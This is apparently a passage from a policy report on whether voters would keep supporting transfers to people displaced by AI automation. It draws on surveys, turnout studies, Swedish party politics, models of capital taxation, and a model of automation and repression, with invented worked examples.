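In *Explaining Social Policy Preferences*, Yotam Margalit (2013) surveyed the same Americans repeatedly from 2007, before the financial crisis, to 2011. The surveys recorded people's views before and after they lost a job, so the results don't depend on comparing unemployed people with others who may always have had different views. Losing a job raised a person's likelihood of supporting more welfare spending by more than 20 percentage points, with a larger change among Republicans than Democrats. The effect faded as people found work again.

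Naumann, Buss and Bähr (2016) took the same approach in the Netherlands in *How Unemployment Experience Affects Support for the Welfare State*, and also found that people became more supportive of public provision for the unemployed after losing a job. The Netherlands has a far more generous welfare state than the United States, so the effect isn't limited to countries where losing a job is especially painful.

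Both studies are stronger evidence of self-interest than of sympathy. If unemployment had taught Margalit's respondents that anyone can lose a job through no fault of their own, their support should have lasted after they were back at work. In Poltier and Pontusson's European survey, too, permanent employees who had recently been insecure were not significantly more supportive than other permanent employees. Displaced people who never find work would presumably go on supporting transfers, but their direct effect on overall support would be limited. If another 10 in every 100 adults were displaced and each became 20 percentage points more likely to support transfers, overall support would rise by 2 points.

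Comparisons between countries also cover the much larger group of people who keep their jobs. *Public Attitudes toward Welfare State Policies* (Blekesaune and Quadagno, 2003) used a 1996 survey of 24 countries and found that people in countries with higher unemployment were more supportive of policies for the unemployed. But several of these countries had recently been communist, and their citizens may have expected more from the state whatever the unemployment rate. *Economic Conditions and Public Attitudes to Welfare Policies* (Blekesaune, 2007) also found more support for state provision where fewer people had jobs.

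American evidence suggests a smaller effect. *The Surprisingly Weak Effect of Recessions on Public Opinion* (Kenworthy and Owens 2011) examined several decades of polls and found that most changes in opinion were modest and temporary. So, contrary to a simple reading of premise 2, high unemployment probably doesn't turn the public against unemployed people, but it may not make the public much more generous either.

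One reason for the weak effect could be that unemployment influences opinion in two opposite ways. As it rises, more of the workers with secure jobs know someone who is out of work, which makes it harder to believe that only lazy people lose their jobs. At the same time, the cost of supporting everyone becomes more visible. The table shows how differently the two might develop if workers are displaced at random. Its cost figures come from the arithmetic behind premise 2.

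| Adults displaced | Chance that at least one of a worker's ten closest friends and relatives is displaced | Monthly cost to each worker of an extra $100 for every displaced person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | $5 |
| 15% | 80% | $18 |
| 30% | 97% | $43 |

Most of the increase in personal contact with displaced workers comes early. By the time 15% of adults are displaced, four workers in five know one of them well, so few people gain their first such contact through later job losses. The cost of supporting the displaced, however, rises at an increasing rate. If sympathy depends mainly on knowing a displaced person, public opinion could therefore become more generous at first and less generous later.

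The table leaves out two complications. Displacement won't be random, and if it falls mostly on a few occupations and towns, many secure workers will know nobody affected and will learn about displaced people from the news or their tax bills. A worker who knows three displaced people may also feel differently from one who knows only one.

Past downturns are probably better evidence of how contact with unemployed people affects voters' support for benefits than of how the cost does. During a recession, a government can borrow to pay benefits and expect tax revenue to recover when people return to work, so employed voters don't have to bear the full cost immediately. If displaced people never return to work, the government can't keep borrowing on that expectation and will eventually have to raise taxes or cut benefits. Surveys that find mild sympathy for unemployed people in recessions may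 therefore overstate how sympathetic voters would be if displacement were lasting.

### When people don't return to work

Voters could plausibly judge people who are out of work for good in either of two opposite ways. The optimistic prediction is that mass displacement removes blame. When 4 people in 100 are unemployed, their neighbours can suppose that those 4 didn't try hard enough. That explanation is much less convincing when 30 in 100 are out of work, including former colleagues whom everybody considered competent.

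An Australian survey of 1,035 people gives this prediction some support. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025), in *Policy interventions for the future of work*, asked people what they expected technology to do to jobs across society. Those concerned about displacement favoured a basic income and taxes on technology companies as well as education and training. But training was still the most popular response. The same political outlook might also lead someone both to expect displacement and to support a basic income.

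Secure workers may also accept that people were not responsible for losing their jobs, but still blame them for not taking other work. During partial automation most people still have jobs, and some employers, perhaps in care or construction, may still be short of staff. Secure workers could therefore blame an unemployed programmer for refusing to become a carer. They may also like to think that they kept their own jobs through skill or foresight, which implies that other people lacked it.

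The pessimistic prediction is that a long absence from work weakens a person's claim to support on grounds of reciprocity. A programmer who loses a job at 50, after 27 years of paying tax, has a good claim to support until retirement. A graduate who is 22 at that time and is never hired will be 39 when the programmer reaches a pension age of 67, and will have paid no tax on wages. As older displaced workers move on to pensions and new graduates take their place, a growing share of people without jobs will have no work record. Voters might then become less sympathetic to them as a group, even if nobody changed their mind about what a given person deserves.

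Displaced people could still contribute without paid work. Jacobs surveyed workers about what they would do if they received a guaranteed income and could no longer do their jobs. Among those who valued their work for its own sake, 57% said they would volunteer or care for others, but 79% of those who worked mainly for the money said they would choose leisure or travel. Voters who already give gig workers less credit than ordinary employees might not give much for unpaid care, and they would certainly give less for travel.

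Existing surveys can't show which prediction is right, because most past unemployment was temporary. There have always been people who never worked again, but most people around them could find jobs, so it was easy to treat a long absence from work as a personal failing.

The speed of automation may determine which effect is stronger. If a third of workers lost their jobs within five years, most displaced people would have recent work records, and voters could see that laziness was not the cause. If employment fell by the same amount over thirty years, mainly because firms stopped hiring, there would be no obvious moment of crisis, and many displaced people would have no work record. Slow automation would give governments more time to prepare, but voters could have less sympathy for the people it displaced.

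Universal payments such as UBI avoid part of the problem, because the state doesn't have to decide who deserves them. Secure workers would receive the same payment as someone who stopped looking for work ten years ago. But these workers would still know that they paid more in tax than they got back, and those who resented this could demand a smaller payment for everyone.

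## Votes, parties and possible coalitions

Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that secure workers and their allies hold power until displaced people are a majority, which, taken literally, means until half of the electorate is out of work. Displaced people could win much earlier if enough employed voters sided with them, or later if many displaced people didn't vote.

### How many votes displaced people would need

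A simple calculation, invented for illustration, gives a rough idea of the threshold. Suppose that an election turns on whether to make transfers more generous and that, for now, only people of working age vote. A share *u* of them is displaced, and all displaced people who vote are in favour. Turnout is *T* among the employed and *S* among the displaced, and a share *a* of employed voters sides with the displaced. The two camps are equal when

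uS + a(1 − u)T = (1 − a)(1 − u)T

which simplifies to

u/(1 − u) = (1 − 2a)T/S

If 70% of employed people and 50% of displaced people vote, and no employed voter sides with the displaced, 58% of working-age adults must be out of work before the displaced win. The threshold falls to 41% if a quarter of employed voters side with them and to 22% if 40% do. Turnout matters less than allies, since raising turnout among the displaced to 70% when a quarter of employed voters side with them would lower the threshold only from 41% to 33%.

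By the same formula, displaced people need support from 46% of employed voters when 10% of working-age adults are displaced, 41% when 20% are, and 35% when 30% are. So support among employed voters could fall by 11 percentage points as displacement rose from 10% to 30% without ending the majority for transfers. Premise 2 implies that support will fall, but premise 4 requires it to fall faster than that. Support also starts close to the required level. In the OECD survey, about half of the people who felt safe from AI wanted higher unemployment benefits, though nobody had told them what it would cost.

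Some displaced people would vote against higher transfers, out of party loyalty or because they hoped to work again. If a fifth of displaced voters did so, the three thresholds would rise from 58% to 70%, from 41% to 54%, and from 22% to 32%.

Pensioners could change the result far more. They already live largely on transfers, and they vote in large numbers. Suppose a quarter of all adults are pensioners and 75% of them vote. The table gives the share of working-age adults who must be displaced before the displaced and their allies win, again assuming that all displaced voters are in favour.

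| Employed voters who side with the displaced | Pensioners split evenly | Three quarters of pensioners in favour | Three quarters of pensioners against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 48% | 69% |
| 25% | 41% | 26% | 56% |
| 40% | 22% | 2% | 41% |

In this example, when 20% of working-age adults are displaced, the displaced cast about 11% of all votes and pensioners cast about 27%. Pensioners have more reason to side with displaced people if pensions and transfers rise by the same formula than if the two compete for a fixed sum.

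The calculation treats transfers as a yes-or-no question, but a winning coalition also has to agree on an amount. Its least generous members can threaten to leave, so they largely decide how much displaced people get. A majority that depends on 40% of employed voters might approve a much smaller increase than displaced people want.

### Whether displaced people would vote

The turnout figures in the example are close to American ones. In the 2024 presidential election, 65.7% of private-sector employees and 75.7% of government workers voted, compared with just over half of unemployed people, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* (2025). Turnout among people aged 65 and over was 74.7%.

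The gap is often smaller in Europe. *Insider-Outsider Representation and Social Democratic Labor Market Policy* (Bürgisser and Kurer, 2019) compared insiders and outsiders in 19 countries using surveys from 2002 to 2016. Turnout was lower among outsiders than insiders by about 13 percentage points in Portugal, 8 in Germany and 2 in Britain, but slightly higher in Switzerland. However, the paper's outsiders include part-time and temporary workers, who may vote more often than people without a job.

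Turnout among displaced people depends heavily on whether unemployment itself stops people from voting. If the unemployed vote less mainly because they tend to be young or poor, an accountant who has always voted will probably keep voting after losing her job.

In Norway, being unemployed seems to make people more likely to vote. *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes*, a master's thesis by Grøtting (2024), used official records to follow the same people through several elections. Unemployed people were much less likely to vote than employed people, but any given person was 2.1 percentage points more likely to vote when unemployed at the time of an election than when employed, after accounting for past unemployment. Results from other countries suggest the opposite. *Doubly disadvantaged* (2023), a British study covering 1991 to 2020, found that experiencing unemployment lowers turnout by around 5%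 of a standard deviation, which is about 2 percentage points where 70% of people vote.

The American effect looks larger and depends on the state of the economy. Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018), in *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, used official surveys of twenty national elections from 1974 to 2014 and accounted for differences in age, income, race and other characteristics. Losing a job reduced turnout by 7.6 percentage points in 1982, when unemployment was highest for the period, and by 7.0 points in 2000, when it was lowest. But in 1982, turnout recovered among people who had been out of work for longer, with those unemployed for 11 to 14 weeks 3.8 points more likely to vote than those unemployed for up to four weeks. In 2000, the difference was only 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

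Aytaç and colleagues think politicians cause this recovery, because when unemployment is high, challengers blame the government, which turns unemployed people's shame into anger. In an experiment shortly before the 2016 election, some unemployed Americans read a news story about a jobless woman, and others read the same story and a text that blamed politicians for unemployment. The story alone made readers feel less guilty but no more inclined to vote. Adding the text made readers angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or half a point among people who hadn't voted in 2012.

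Mass displacement could therefore lead displaced people to vote, if some party has a reason to blame the government for it. However, the American data cover only people who are still looking for work, and unemployment that lasts weeks rather than decades. Graduates who never find a job may be harder to mobilise. Fewer than half of Americans aged 18 to 24 voted in 2024, and Grøtting reviews research suggesting that people pick up the habit of voting when young, partly from colleagues. Turnout among displaced people might start high, while most are former professionals, then fall as people who have never worked replace them.

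### The Swedish Social Democrats' dilemma

Voters can only choose among the policies that parties offer. Rueda theorised that social democratic parties side with insiders. Lindvall and Rueda (2013) argue in *The Insider–Outsider Dilemma* that these parties lose votes whichever group they favour. If they favour insiders, outsiders stop voting or turn to radical parties, and if they favour outsiders, insiders move to the centre-right.

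They tested this on Sweden, where strong and inclusive unions should have made the conflict milder than elsewhere. The table gives their estimates of how a typical member of the labour force would have voted as an outsider and as an insider. The Moderates are the main centre-right party.

| Election | Social Democrats: outsider | Social Democrats: insider | Moderates: outsider | Moderates: insider | Not voting: outsider | Not voting: insider |
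|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 53% | 46% | 19% | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| 1998 | 34% | 37% | 20% | 31% | 16% | 9% |
| 2002 | 38% | 38% | 14% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| 2006 | 40% | 32% | 18% | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| 2010 | 31% | 25% | 23% | 37% | 5% | 4% |

In 1994 the Social Democrats campaigned on reducing unemployment, which appealed to both insiders and outsiders. In 1998 unemployment was still high, but the party said less about it and promised to cap childcare fees, which mainly helped families on middle and high incomes. Outsiders responded by voting for the more radical Left Party or not voting at all.

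The election of 2006 is more worrying for displaced people. The Moderates promised to cut taxes on earnings and to cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, while the Social Democrats defended the benefits. The centre-right won and had put most of its changes to unemployment insurance into law by early 2007. It then cut taxes on earnings several times, and people on benefits did not qualify for the cuts. Benefits therefore fell relative to after-tax earnings, both because benefits were cut and because workers paid less tax. The government won again in 2010. Unemployment was only 7% to 8% during this period.

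So secure workers can help to elect a government that cuts transfers. But the Moderates' gains among insiders in 2006 may partly have been a recovery from an unusually bad result in 2002. Their support among insiders was still below its 1994 and 1998 levels, and was clearly higher only in 2010. Insiders may also have voted for the tax cuts without caring much about the benefit cuts that helped to pay for them.

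After the 2010 defeat, the departing Social Democratic leader, Mona Sahlin, proposed unemployment insurance that would protect middle earners well during short spells without work but stop after a fixed time. That would suit insiders who expect to find another job, but displaced people would lose their income when it ended.

In Sweden in the 2000s, about 30% of outsiders had become insiders by the next election, so outsiders had some hope of moving up. Only about 5% of insiders had become outsiders. If people displaced by automation have almost no chance of moving back, parties can't win them over by promising jobs and have to offer money.

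### When social democrats side with outsiders

Bürgisser and Kurer argue that social democrats are not simply a party for insiders. They note that these parties give significant attention to outsiders' concerns in election campaigns, and that labour market reforms in continental and southern Europe since 2000 have favoured outsiders surprisingly often. They attribute this to parties responding to any group that makes up a large enough share of their own voters.

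Estimates of each group's share of the social democratic vote combine its size, turnout and likelihood of voting social democratic. In Denmark, insiders supplied about 44% of the party's votes and outsiders 12%. In the Netherlands the two groups were almost equal, at 28% and 27%, and in Spain outsiders supplied more than insiders, at 32% against 25%. In Sweden, insiders supplied more than twice as many of the party's votes as outsiders, which may be why defending outsiders hurt the Social Democrats so much.

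Bürgisser and Kurer then examined 1,045 changes to labour market policy in nine countries between 2000 and 2016. Where social democratic parties got few of their votes from outsiders, their governments tended to make outsiders worse off, as Rueda's theory predicts. This tendency disappeared once outsiders supplied more than about 25% of the votes. In spending data from all 19 countries, social democrats in government spent more on unemployment benefits and similar payments once outsiders supplied about a fifth of their votes. Where outsiders supplied 30%, replacing a government that had no social democrats with an entirely social democratic one was associated with extra spending of about 0.2% of GDP a year.

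This is a serious objection to premise 4, because a fifth of one party's voters is far less than half of the electorate. Displaced people could gain influence long before they became a majority if the party they supported was in government. But causation could also run the other way, since outsiders may vote for a party because it already helps them. And most of the outsiders in these countries had jobs and paid taxes, so supporting them cost less than supporting displaced people would.

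### Automation and voting so far

People who lose out from automation don't necessarily turn to the left. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, cite several studies in which workers exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties. If displaced workers did the same, they would add few votes for social democrats and might instead strengthen parties that propose limits on immigration.

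AI seems to have had a different effect in the United States, at least while it was creating jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections by how much AI-related vacancies added to the number of vacancies per unemployed person. A typical difference on this measure, equivalent to about 0.1% more AI vacancies, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

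The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in hiring. Antoniades and colleagues give an explanation that has little to do with transfers. They argue that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a better local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated people who tend to vote Democratic. In 2024 the governing party was also the party of the left, so a Republican president might have received much of the same reward. If AI began to destroy more jobs than it created, voters might punish whichever party was in office, even one that had raised benefits.

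### What parliaments propose about AI and jobs

Chueri and Törnberg provide the broadest evidence on what parties say about AI. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, searched them for terms related to AI and automation, and used a language model to identify the 5,317 that dealt with work. They also used the model to record whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what response the speaker proposed. Its classifications closely matched those of human coders on a sample of speeches.

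| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and investment | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Rights for workers, limits on surveillance, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours |

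Compensation came up only 125 times in more than three years, and over a third of those mentions concerned shorter working hours. Yet job loss and insecure incomes made up 53% of what politicians said about AI as a threat to work. They mostly responded by proposing to regulate the technology.

Parties differed much more over AI itself than over compensation. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work, and regulation was the radical left's main response. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats called AI an opportunity in 80% to 86% of their speeches that took a clear view. The radical right agreed with them, although it might have been expected to speak for workers who fear automation. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat but proposed regulation and adoption about equally often. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at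 similar rates and, on balance, favoured adoption. The little support for compensation came almost entirely from the left.

Parties can support transfers despite the 2.3% figure. Most of these countries already have unemployment benefits, and a politician who is content with them doesn't need to mention them in a speech about AI. Few people had lost their jobs to AI by early 2026, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could bring compensation onto the agenda. What parties say in speeches may also differ from the laws they pass.

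Even so, this silence could let the relative benefit erode, because stopping a slow fall takes a deliberate decision, and nobody may propose one if parties spend their time on how to adopt AI. Discussion of AI and work together took up well under 1% of parliamentary speech even in 2026, so displaced people may also lack the angry campaigns that seem to bring unemployed Americans to the polls. Opposition parties are the most likely to change this, since they describe AI as a threat more often than governing parties do.

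### Five possible coalitions

While displaced people are a minority, their income depends on which groups form alliances. Employed people have most of the votes. Capital owners, who live mainly on profits, rents and shares, have few votes but plenty of money. At least five alignments are possible, and a country could move between them as automation spreads.

Employed and displaced people could unite to tax capital owners. The simplest bargain would be to pay the revenue to every adult in equal amounts. Displaced people would want this split fixed in law, so that secure workers couldn't later keep most of the money. The alliance would work only if the state could tax the profits and workers owned little capital or feared for their jobs. Lindvall and Rueda note that the Swedish Social Democrats united groups with different interests before, bringing together workers and farmers in the 1930s,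 and manual and office workers in the 1950s. An AI dividend was popular in Verasight's poll, which suggests that many Americans would like such a bargain.

Employed people and owners could instead agree to lower taxes by cutting benefits for displaced people, as in Sweden after 2006. This works best when displaced people are few or rarely vote, and when benefits go only to people without work, so that employed voters lose nothing from a cut. More displacement would make the bargain more tempting but less likely to win elections. If workers alone pay for transfers, a rise in displacement from 10% to 30% of working-age adults makes the same cut in benefits per recipient worth almost four times as much to each worker, but it also angers three times as many people.

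A coalition of workers against automation would unite everyone who fears for their job, whatever their contract. Limits on automation would let these workers keep their jobs, while firms would give up some savings. The most prominent American example is the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 to stop new AI data centres from being built. Such a coalition needs threatened workers to outnumber those who expect AI to raise their pay, and it will struggle if foreign competitors can automate freely. People who have already lost their jobs would gain only if the limits reopened some jobs or a robot tax paid for transfers.

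Owners and displaced people could also ally against protected workers. Owners would get the freedom to replace staff, and displaced people would get a share of the extra profits. Lindvall and Rueda cite Spain's traditional right, which stressed the need to reduce insiders' privileges in the late 1990s, as an example of where outsiders may turn when the left neglects them. Spanish outsiders could hope for the jobs that looser rules might open up. If machines took those jobs, displaced people would have no reason to join the alliance unless the money was guaranteed, and owners would have a strong incentive to stop paying once the rules had changed. Many displaced people would also have partners or children whose jobs the new rules put at risk. Most unemployed people in the French survey opposed weaker protection for permanent staff, which is another reason to doubt that such an alliance would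 form.

Finally, citizens with and without jobs could unite against migrants. Displaced citizens would keep their transfers, employed citizens would pay less tax, and migrants would lose access to benefits or jobs. This coalition needs a party that voters trust to carry out the exclusion, and it is easier to form where many migrants can't vote. The French Front National attracted unemployed voters, and in Wu's experiment Americans reacted to the threat from technology by supporting restrictions on foreigners. But the savings would be modest. If migrants were 10% of the people on transfers, excluding them would let the state raise everyone else's benefit by only 11%. As more citizens lost their jobs, migrants would probably become a smaller share of claimants, so excluding them would save a smaller share of spending on transfers. If the state also drove out migrants who had jobs, it would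 lose their taxes.

### People with a stake on both sides

Many voters would belong to more than one of these groups. Suppose that half of all displaced people live with an employed partner, and that a quarter of other employed voters side with the displaced. If all of these partners also sided with the displaced, the share of people who would have to be displaced for their side to win a majority would fall from 41% to about 25%. But Häusermann and colleagues found that only women's views depended on their partner's position in the labour market. If only half of the employed partners changed sides, the threshold would be about 31%.

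The conflict between workers and owners is more complicated when workers own shares. A state could tax all investment returns at 25% and use the money to pay every displaced person an extra $200 a month. A displaced programmer whose shares return 4% a year would gain $2,400 a year from the payment and lose 1% of the value of the shares to the tax. The programmer would gain overall if the shares were worth less than $240,000. If AI pushed returns up to 8%, the limit would be $120,000. If the state denied the payment to people with savings, the programmer would pay the tax and get nothing.

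Any employed worker who owns shares loses from this tax, because only displaced people receive the money. If a fifth of adults are displaced, the same revenue could pay every adult $40 a month instead. At a 4% return, an employed worker with shares worth less than $48,000 would then gain. The equal payment would win over many more employed voters, but displaced people would get a fifth of what they get when the money goes only to them.

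## Capital owners, the tax base and the pace of automation

The amount secure workers pay to support displaced people depends on who else pays. When 20% of adults are displaced, an extra $100 a month for each displaced person costs each worker $25, according to the arithmetic behind premise 2. If capital owners covered four-fifths of that, each worker would pay only $5, and the premise would be much weaker. Owners should be able to afford it, since automation shifts income from wages to profits. But the state has to be able to tax those profits, and owners may resist. In the small model, secure workers also kept most of the revenue from capital taxes.

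### A tax base made of wages

Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe labour income and consumption as the two main bases of modern tax systems. Rich countries rely most on labour income, and Korinek and Lockwood warn that AI may erode it just when redistribution is most needed.

US tax revenue depends less on wages than this suggests. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, put average American tax rates between 2007 and 2019 at 23.1% on labour income and 31.9% on capital income. In their model of the US economy, labour receives about 62% of all income, which implies that wages supplied roughly 54% of the revenue from the two taxes. At those rates, a shift of income from wages to profits would raise revenue. But most of those years came before the 2017 law that cut the federal tax rate on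 company profits from 35% to 21%. Profits from AI may also be taxed at a lower rate than the average, because shareholders owe no tax on a rise in share price until they sell.

Across rich countries, about a third of what an employee costs a firm goes in tax, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026). At that rate, a worker who takes home $48,000 a year in the invented country from the start of this report costs the firm $72,000, of which the state collects $24,000. If software that costs $7,200 a year replaces this worker and the firm keeps the $64,800 saving as profit, a 20% tax on that profit brings in $12,960. The state loses about $11,000 in revenue and, if the worker qualifies, starts paying a benefit of $19,200.

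To leave the budget unchanged, the state would have to take two-thirds of the extra profit. That would cover the state's loss and still leave the owners with a gain of $21,600 a year, but the rate is far above normal taxes on profits. If competition forced the firm to cut its prices instead, the gain would go to customers, and a profit tax would not capture it.

ITIF, the think tank that criticised Blue Rose's polling, opposes taxes on AI and considers the danger to revenue exaggerated. In the model behind ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year before tax revenue dropped. A fall of about that size took 37 years in the data Atolia and colleagues use, which end in 2012. Revenue may well keep growing if automation is gradual, but the number of claimants would also grow, and steady revenue can't maintain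 benefits if that number triples.

### Taxing capital instead

The simplest remedy is to raise the tax on all capital income and pay out the proceeds as a UBI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that this would reduce income inequality under both partial and full automation, as long as the payment rises with capital income. They expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than profits, which could gradually erode its relative value.

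A public wealth fund would avoid annual arguments over the rate. The state would hold shares in companies and give every adult an equal claim to the returns, so payments would automatically rise and fall with profits. Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal in which large firms would have to give part of their stock to such a fund. People couldn't be allowed to sell their claims, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

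Other proposals single out AI. Wossnig lists several that Americans made in 2026, most of them based on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on token charges, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models. Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge per token, but the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge of 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens would be twenty times their price a year later. A percentage surcharge avoids this problem because it falls with the price.

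Growiec and colleagues doubt that any tax on AI software would raise revenue for long. They expect software to become plentiful, so that most income eventually goes to the owners of scarce hardware such as chips and robots. A tax on compute, the hardware that AI runs on, would then keep its base longer than a tax on tokens.

The main obstacle to all these taxes is that capital can move. Rich people seem fairly reluctant to leave. One estimate that Wossnig uses implies that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%. Profits move more easily, since a company can keep its software in a low-tax country and charge its foreign branches for using it.

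Losing tax revenue to automation is a particular problem for countries that import AI. When a French firm replaces a translator with an American model, France loses the tax on the translator's wages, while much of the profit leaves the country as a licence fee. In Wossnig's simulations, taxes on company profits, robots and compute capture little of this profit. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country can capture it, and so can a tax on the licence fee when it crosses the border. Even in Wossnig's cautious scenario, these profits are about an eighth of national output.

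Governments could also tax things that can't be moved abroad, most obviously land, but natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Korinek and Lockwood find that consumption taxes may become a main source of revenue while AI is displacing labour. Such taxes are hard to avoid by moving profits abroad, but displaced people would pay them too, so their benefits would have to rise to keep their real value.

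### Workers who vote for lower taxes on owners

Atolia and colleagues model how workers would tax capital if they had full control of policy. Workers are the majority but own no capital, all of which belongs to a small group of entrepreneurs. The government spends about 9% of output on its basic functions, taxes wages and capital income, and pays every worker the same transfer, a partial UBI. Workers choose the taxes that are best for them over time and can commit to their plan.

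They tax capital less heavily than they could, because a higher tax would lead entrepreneurs to invest less and would lower wages. With figures for the US economy, they tax capital income at 45% and wages at 9% in the long run. The transfer equals 6% of the capital stock each year, so it grows with capital.

Atolia and colleagues then let capital take over another eighth of all tasks, which lowers labour's share of income from 60% to 50%. In the long run, hourly wages rise by 69% and the transfer by 137%. Although the voters are entirely selfish, the income of someone living on the transfer alone rises from 21% of a worker's income to 29%.

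During the transition, however, workers vote for lower capital taxes and smaller transfers, because they want entrepreneurs to invest faster and wages to rise sooner. Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, this policy raises workers' welfare by only 0.7% but entrepreneurs' by 21.6%.

Everyone in the model can work, so workers who give up part of the transfer now get higher wages later. Displaced people would lose the same part of the transfer and never get the higher wages. Transfers might therefore fall during partial automation even if secure workers did not object to taxing the rich, because people with jobs can live on their current wages while they wait for higher ones.

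### Voting on automation itself

Voters could limit automation instead of taxing its proceeds. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) assumes that how much automation a household wants depends on how much of its income comes from capital.

Suppose output per person is 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. Automation raises output to 110, split equally between wages and capital income. A voter with an average wage and no capital loses 5. A voter with an average wage and a third of the average person's capital breaks even, and one with more capital gains. Wealth is much less equal than wages, so the median voter has little capital and, in Jacobs and Zamparelli's model, chooses less automation than the market would produce. If political influence depended on wealth instead, the country might automate too much. Both tendencies become stronger as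 wealth becomes more concentrated.

In this example, a public fund that gave everyone an equal claim to a third of all capital would remove the average earner's reason to oppose automation. Owners might therefore accept such a fund in exchange for being allowed to automate.

*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models parties that compete for votes by promising to limit automation and share out its gains. In the model, AI displaces low-skilled workers more easily than high-skilled ones. If automation is very productive, the government does not limit it. Every worker is then at risk of displacement, but the whole surplus goes to the working population, and most workers can expect to earn more than before. If the gains are small, the government restricts automation enough to protect high-skilled workers, including the worker with median skills. The remaining workers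 stay at risk and get no compensation.

This fits the pessimistic argument closely, because the pivotal voter votes for transfers only when at risk. It also suggests that mediocre AI could be worse for displaced people than very powerful AI. But Roy and Saha's parties can distribute the surplus only if the state can collect it. A country that imports its AI and can't tax the licence fees might behave as if the gains were small, however productive the technology was.

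### Redistribution or repression

In these models, owners have no political means of resisting the majority. In *Automation and Repression*, by contrast, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) assume that owners control the state and that workers can threaten them only with a revolt that would take away their capital.

A revolt succeeds if enough workers join it. Nobody knows exactly how many are needed, but each worker has a rough idea of how strong the regime is. A worker who stays at home keeps a wage *w*. One who joins gives up the wage, bears a cost *c*, and gets a reward *b* if the revolt succeeds. A worker who is just undecided has no idea how many others will join, and considers every turnout from nobody to everybody equally likely. The regime then survives with probability

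(w + c)/b

Higher wages make the regime safer because they give workers more to lose. The reward is proportional to capital income per worker, so higher profits increase it and make the regime less safe.

Suppose the reward for joining a revolt is twice the capital income per worker, and joining costs only the lost wage. With wages of 60 and capital income of 40, the regime survives with a probability of 60/80, or 75%. If automation moves both to 55, the probability falls to 50%. Capital income rises by 15, but owners' expected income falls from 30 to 27.5. Each firm still gains from automating because its own decision hardly affects the risk of revolt, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. If the owners' state had no other way to respond to the threat, it would limit automation to the level at which total wages are highest.

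The state can also tax everyone's income and provide public services that workers lose if they revolt, or it can pay for repression that keeps the risk of a successful revolt low. Redistribution costs owners more as automation advances, because workers have less in wages to lose and the state has to give them more in services. Repression costs a fixed share of output, however low wages fall.

The table applies the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues to invented figures. Workers value public services at three times their cost, and the reward for revolt is four times the capital income per worker. Repression costs 20% of output and leaves a 5% risk of a successful revolt. For simplicity, both policies start from the same division of income, although in the model the state would automate more under repression.

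| Owners' share of income before tax | Tax rate with redistribution | Chance that owners keep their capital with redistribution | Share of output owners can expect with redistribution | Share of output owners can expect with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 94% | 23% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 75% | 23% | 29% |
| 70% | 44% | 54% | 21% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 38% | 19% | 76% |

Capital owners who receive 40% of all income do slightly better by redistributing than by repressing. Once they receive half, they prefer repression, and its advantage grows as their share rises.

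As capital accumulates, automation advances and repression becomes more tempting. The state redistributes permanently if the threat of revolt is weak enough and represses from the beginning if it is strong. If the threat is intermediate, the state redistributes at first and switches to repression once there is enough capital. In that case, people who depended on public support would lose it late in the process, when they had the least chance of earning a living. The result doesn't change if firms also invent new tasks for workers.

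Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to a country that starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the state can collect. Owners can stage a coup and set up a repressive state, and they do so when democracy costs them more than repression would. With the invented figures, owners who receive 40% of all income would tolerate a tax of up to 53%. Those who receive half would tolerate up to 43%, slightly less than the long-run capital tax that workers choose in Atolia and colleagues' model. At full automation, the limit is 24%.

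Workers in this extension don't try to avoid the coup. If they saw it coming, they would presumably keep the tax just below the limit. Democracy would survive, but however many people needed support, owners would pay only about a fifth of output, roughly what repression would cost them.

### How plausible the repression result is

The result depends largely on the cost of repression, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate. In their plotted example of a state that switches from redistribution to repression, repression costs 65% of output, far more than any country normally spends on its police and army. If it cost 5% in the table above, owners with 40% of all income could expect 33% of output from repression and only 23% from redistribution. Rich democracies have had capital shares around that level for years without turning to mass repression. Either repression costs owners much more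 than soldiers' wages, perhaps through lost trade and the flight of skilled people, or owners don't control these states.

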